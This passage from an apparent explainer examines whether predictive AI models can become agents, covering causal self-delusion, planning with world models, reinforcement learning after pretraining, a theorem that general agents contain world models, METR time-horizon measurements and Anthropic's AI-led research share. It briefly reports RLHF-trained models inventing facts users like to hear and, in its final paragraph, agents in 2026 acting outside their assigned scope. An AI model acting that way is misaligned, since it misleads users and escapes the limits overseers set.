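$$P(\theta \mid do(a), o) \propto P(\theta)\, P(o \mid \theta, a) .$$

The second formula leaves out $P(a \mid \theta)$, because an action the model chose without knowing the location is no evidence about it. Ortega and colleagues conclude that an agent can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves.

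The extra factor can outweigh real evidence. Suppose the expert was right 90 percent of the time, and the model, choosing at random, settles on box 1. A sensor that is right 70 percent of the time then reports a frog in that box. The chance of a prize there is now 30 percent, but a model that counts its own choice as evidence arrives at 79 percent and opens the box. (The numbers are invented.)

Something similar could happen in text. People who write that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers have usually seen the menu. A model might write the same sentence as a guess and then treat it as evidence that the restaurant serves them. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that brings up cheeseburgers again after a customer has corrected it twice.

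The error does not arise when the records contain everything the expert used to decide. Lampinen and colleagues' expert had to discover the connections through experiments that were included in the records, which probably helps explain why imitation worked there. Developers can also train a model to treat its own actions as interventions, but they must know the situation's causal structure to do this correctly. The error therefore comes from one way of using a predictor and does not show that predictors cannot become agents.

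### Planning with a predictive model

An agent can instead use its predictor to simulate the outcome of each action, then choose the action with the best outcome. This lets it pursue goals that nobody in the records pursued. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that a model used this way needs to reproduce only the properties of reality that matter for the task. For instance, a delivery company planning its routes needs to predict traffic but not the colour of the cars.

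Researchers at Princeton used a predictor to train a model that adjusts a nuclear fusion reactor, The New Atlantis reports. They wanted to stop the reactor's magnetic field from "tearing", which lets plasma escape. They first trained a neural network on experimental data to predict the pressure of the plasma and the risk of tearing. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second model to adjust the reactor, and graded its choices by the consequences the first model predicted. The researchers themselves set the goal of high pressure without tearing.

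With four possible actions at each step, a planning agent has about a million ways to act over ten steps, so it has to ignore most of them. Errors in the predictor also do more damage in planning than in ordinary forecasting. If ten actions are equally good and the predictor misjudges each one slightly, the planner picks the one that the predictor overrates most. An agent that checks the result after every action can correct some of these mistakes, but only if the first action did no lasting harm.

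### Reinforcement learning on top of pretraining

Companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to turn language models into agents. An early form of this training helped make ChatGPT a useful assistant in 2022. Human testers compared pairs of answers, and developers trained a separate network, the reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The developers then adjusted the language model's weights so that it produced answers with higher predicted ratings.

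The result of this training depends on what people reward. Testers tended to prefer long answers, so the models became wordy. The models also sometimes invented facts that a user might like to hear. According to The New Atlantis, GPT-4 scored 90 percent on an economics exam without this training and 77 percent with it, although the two versions did about equally well across many tests.

For tasks such as programming, a computer can check the result. In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task many times, a program tests each attempt, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. Suppose people try to fix a certain kind of bug with method A 20 percent of the time and method B 80 percent. Method A works in 90 percent of cases and method B in 10 percent. The table compares a model that imitates people with one that has shifted towards method A through reinforcement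 learning.

| Model | Uses method A | Success rate | Log loss when predicting people's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% | 26% | 0.72 bits |
| After reinforcement learning | 80% | 74% | 1.92 bits |

The second model is better at programming than the first but worse at predicting human programmers. Its probabilities now form a policy, a rule for choosing actions, instead of describing what a person would do next.

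Pretraining still matters, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes occurs. If a pretrained model solves a problem once in 100 attempts, it will have about ten successes to learn from in 1,000 attempts. A model that produces random characters might never solve it. Human writing gives the language model a starting point that AIXI lacks. Hutter says a robot controlled by AIXI would start with almost no knowledge of the world and would run out of battery without a teacher.

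In the Dwarkesh Podcast essay on learning at work, Patel asks whether a model trained on millions of checkable tasks could have given Lyndon Johnson advice on winning his 1948 Senate race that was better than his own judgment. Because nobody can rerun an election for practice, the model would have to use skills learned on other tasks. Patel treats this as an open question that more training could answer.

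### Why a general agent must contain a predictive model

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a model of the world, however its developers trained it. Some researchers have hoped to build general agents without such a model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that, because the world is its own best model, an agent could respond directly to what it senses.

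The agent receives a goal made up of several sub-goals, such as reaching one room and then another, and it can handle sequences of up to $n$ sub-goals. Its failure rate $\delta$ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. With $\delta = 0.1$, it achieves every goal at least 90 percent as often as the best agent could.

The proof shows how to recover the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a button opens a door with an unknown probability. A researcher asks the agent to press it ten times and have the door open either at most three times or at least four times. The agent's first move shows which goal it has chosen. If the true probability is 30 percent, the first goal succeeds about 65 percent of the time, so a good agent chooses it. When the researcher lowers the limit from three to two, that goal succeeds only 38 percent of the time, and the agent should switch. The researcher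 can infer from where the agent switches that the probability is about 30 percent.

Let $P$ be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and $\hat{P}$ the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. The theorem guarantees that

$$|\hat{P} - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}} .$$

The table gives the largest possible error when the true probability is 50 percent.

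| Sub-goals in a sequence ($n$) | Failure rate ($\delta$) | Largest error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10% | 23.6 |
| 101 | 10% | 7.5 |
| 1,001 | 10% | 2.4 |
| 1,001 | 90% | 7.1 |

An agent that often fails must still contain a fairly accurate model if it can sometimes achieve goals with 1,000 sub-goals. Rare events are an exception. If an event has a probability of 0.1 percent, the model of an agent with $n = 101$ and $\delta = 0.1$ could be wrong by almost 0.5 percentage points, nearly five times the true value.

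Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not contain a model. It only has to identify the action most likely to succeed now, and its choice does not reveal each action's probability of success. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered quite accurate models even from agents that violated the theorem's assumptions by failing completely at some goals. The models' average error fell as the agents mastered longer goals.

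The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, fixed rules and nothing hidden from the agent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to partly hidden environments and to agents that handle a narrower range of goals. Both results show that an agent's behaviour contains enough information for someone else to reconstruct a model of the environment, but not that the agent uses such a model to plan.

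The proof strongly supports the claim that prediction is a component of general intelligence, at least where intelligence means success at many long tasks. It does not support the claim that prediction is sufficient, because it derives a predictive model from a capable agent, and the reverse does not follow. GenCast, for example, contains an excellent model of the weather but pursues no goal.

The theorem also requires predictions of what will happen if the agent takes a given action. A low loss on text does not guarantee these, just as Vafa and colleagues' orbit model predicted positions accurately without being able to supply the forces. As Richens and colleagues say, an accurate model of consequences could in principle let an agent work out a good policy for any well-defined goal. The agent would still need to have a goal and do the planning.

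### How long a task can an agent complete?

METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures autonomy by the length of the tasks that agents complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on a range of tasks and gave the same tasks to AI agents. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long human experts take on tasks that the model should complete half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024.

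To calculate a horizon, METR runs a model about eight times on each task and fits a curve to the results, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. The curve has the same shape as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. If $t$ is the time a person needs and $h$ is the model's horizon, then

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}} ,$$

where $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

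A model with a long horizon can still be unreliable on long tasks. With a horizon of 10 hours and $\beta = 0.6$ (an invented value), a model would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 2 hours, but 99 percent of the time only on tasks of about 3 minutes. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out that the horizon also doesn't measure how long a model can work unattended. A model might take 20 minutes to finish a task that takes a person 10 hours.

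The trend held when METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models in January with a new set of tasks. Most of the new estimates were within the old margins of error. By spring 2026, METR had estimated horizons of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considered estimates above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had at the time, and it excludes models with longer horizons when it fits the trend.

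A model's horizon depends on where it starts to fail. Suppose a model solves 90 percent of the longest tasks in the set, which take people 16 hours. Its horizon is about 73 hours if the curve's slope, $\beta$, is 1, and about 200 hours if $\beta$ is 0.6. The data contain too few failures to determine which slope is right, so the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

There are doubts about shorter horizons too. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. The systems found tasks that take people 30 minutes hardly more difficult than tasks that take 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes the difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A straight line on METR's graph can hide this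 difference.

The choice of tasks may matter more. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that a computer could grade every task in METR's original set, and that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026) compared METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and found much shorter horizons in real research work. At an 80 percent success rate, OpenAI's internal horizon also grew far more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's trend.

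METR has started to address the problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published its latest results in the same month, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Models continued to improve exponentially on some tasks with checkable answers. But METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and the models judged philosophical arguments less well than people did.

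### How much research do models lead?

Anthropic has published a more direct measure of autonomy in research. In September 2026, it reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work, up from less than 1 percent in February. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and people still supervised the work that Claude led. The figure also depends on how the company divides research into pieces, so a model could lead many routine experiments while people made the few decisions that set the direction of the research.

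Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October. METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI but considered that share very uncertain.

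AI can speed up research just by assisting people, so faster research does not show that AI is working autonomously. Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mainly assisted them and that fully autonomous contributions were still secondary, though METR saw signs that this would soon change. Their account is compatible with the 26 percent, which includes supervised work and leaves about three quarters to people. In informal polls, employees had estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence. Outsiders cannot check the main conclusion, because Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

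### Carrying out goals and choosing them

In all these measurements, a person decides what the agent should achieve. METR sets the task and the standard for success, and Anthropic's staff set the company's research priorities. Even AIXI, which plans perfectly over its whole life, receives its rewards from outside. If someone changed the rewards, it would pursue the new ones just as effectively.

An agent on a long task sets some subgoals for itself. A model assigned to make a program faster may decide to measure which part is slow and then rewrite that part. These subgoals serve the assigned goal, so they show autonomy in the ordinary sense. To set its own overall goals, the model would have to decide that the program's speed was worth improving, or that something else mattered more.

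Developers can make an agent less dependent on assigned tasks by rewarding it for curiosity. Dupoux and colleagues list novelty and the agent's influence over its surroundings among the rewards an agent can generate internally. Such an agent still follows a reward formula that its designers chose, even though it decides what to explore. But evolution arguably gave people hunger and curiosity in much the same way, and we still regard people's goals as their own. The origin of a goal may therefore matter less than whether the agent can examine and change it, an ability that a time horizon does not measure.

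In 2026, AI agents at leading companies sometimes acted outside their assigned scope. An agent may do this to achieve its assigned goal in a way nobody thought to forbid, as AIXI would if that brought the most reward. An agent with an independent goal could take the same action, so the action alone does not show which explanation is right. Researchers would learn more by giving the agent different assignments. If the agent stops the behaviour when it no longer helps with the task, the behaviour was probably a means to the assigned goal. If the agent continues even when the behaviour hinders the task, an independent goal becomes more likely, although a habit from training could have the same effect.
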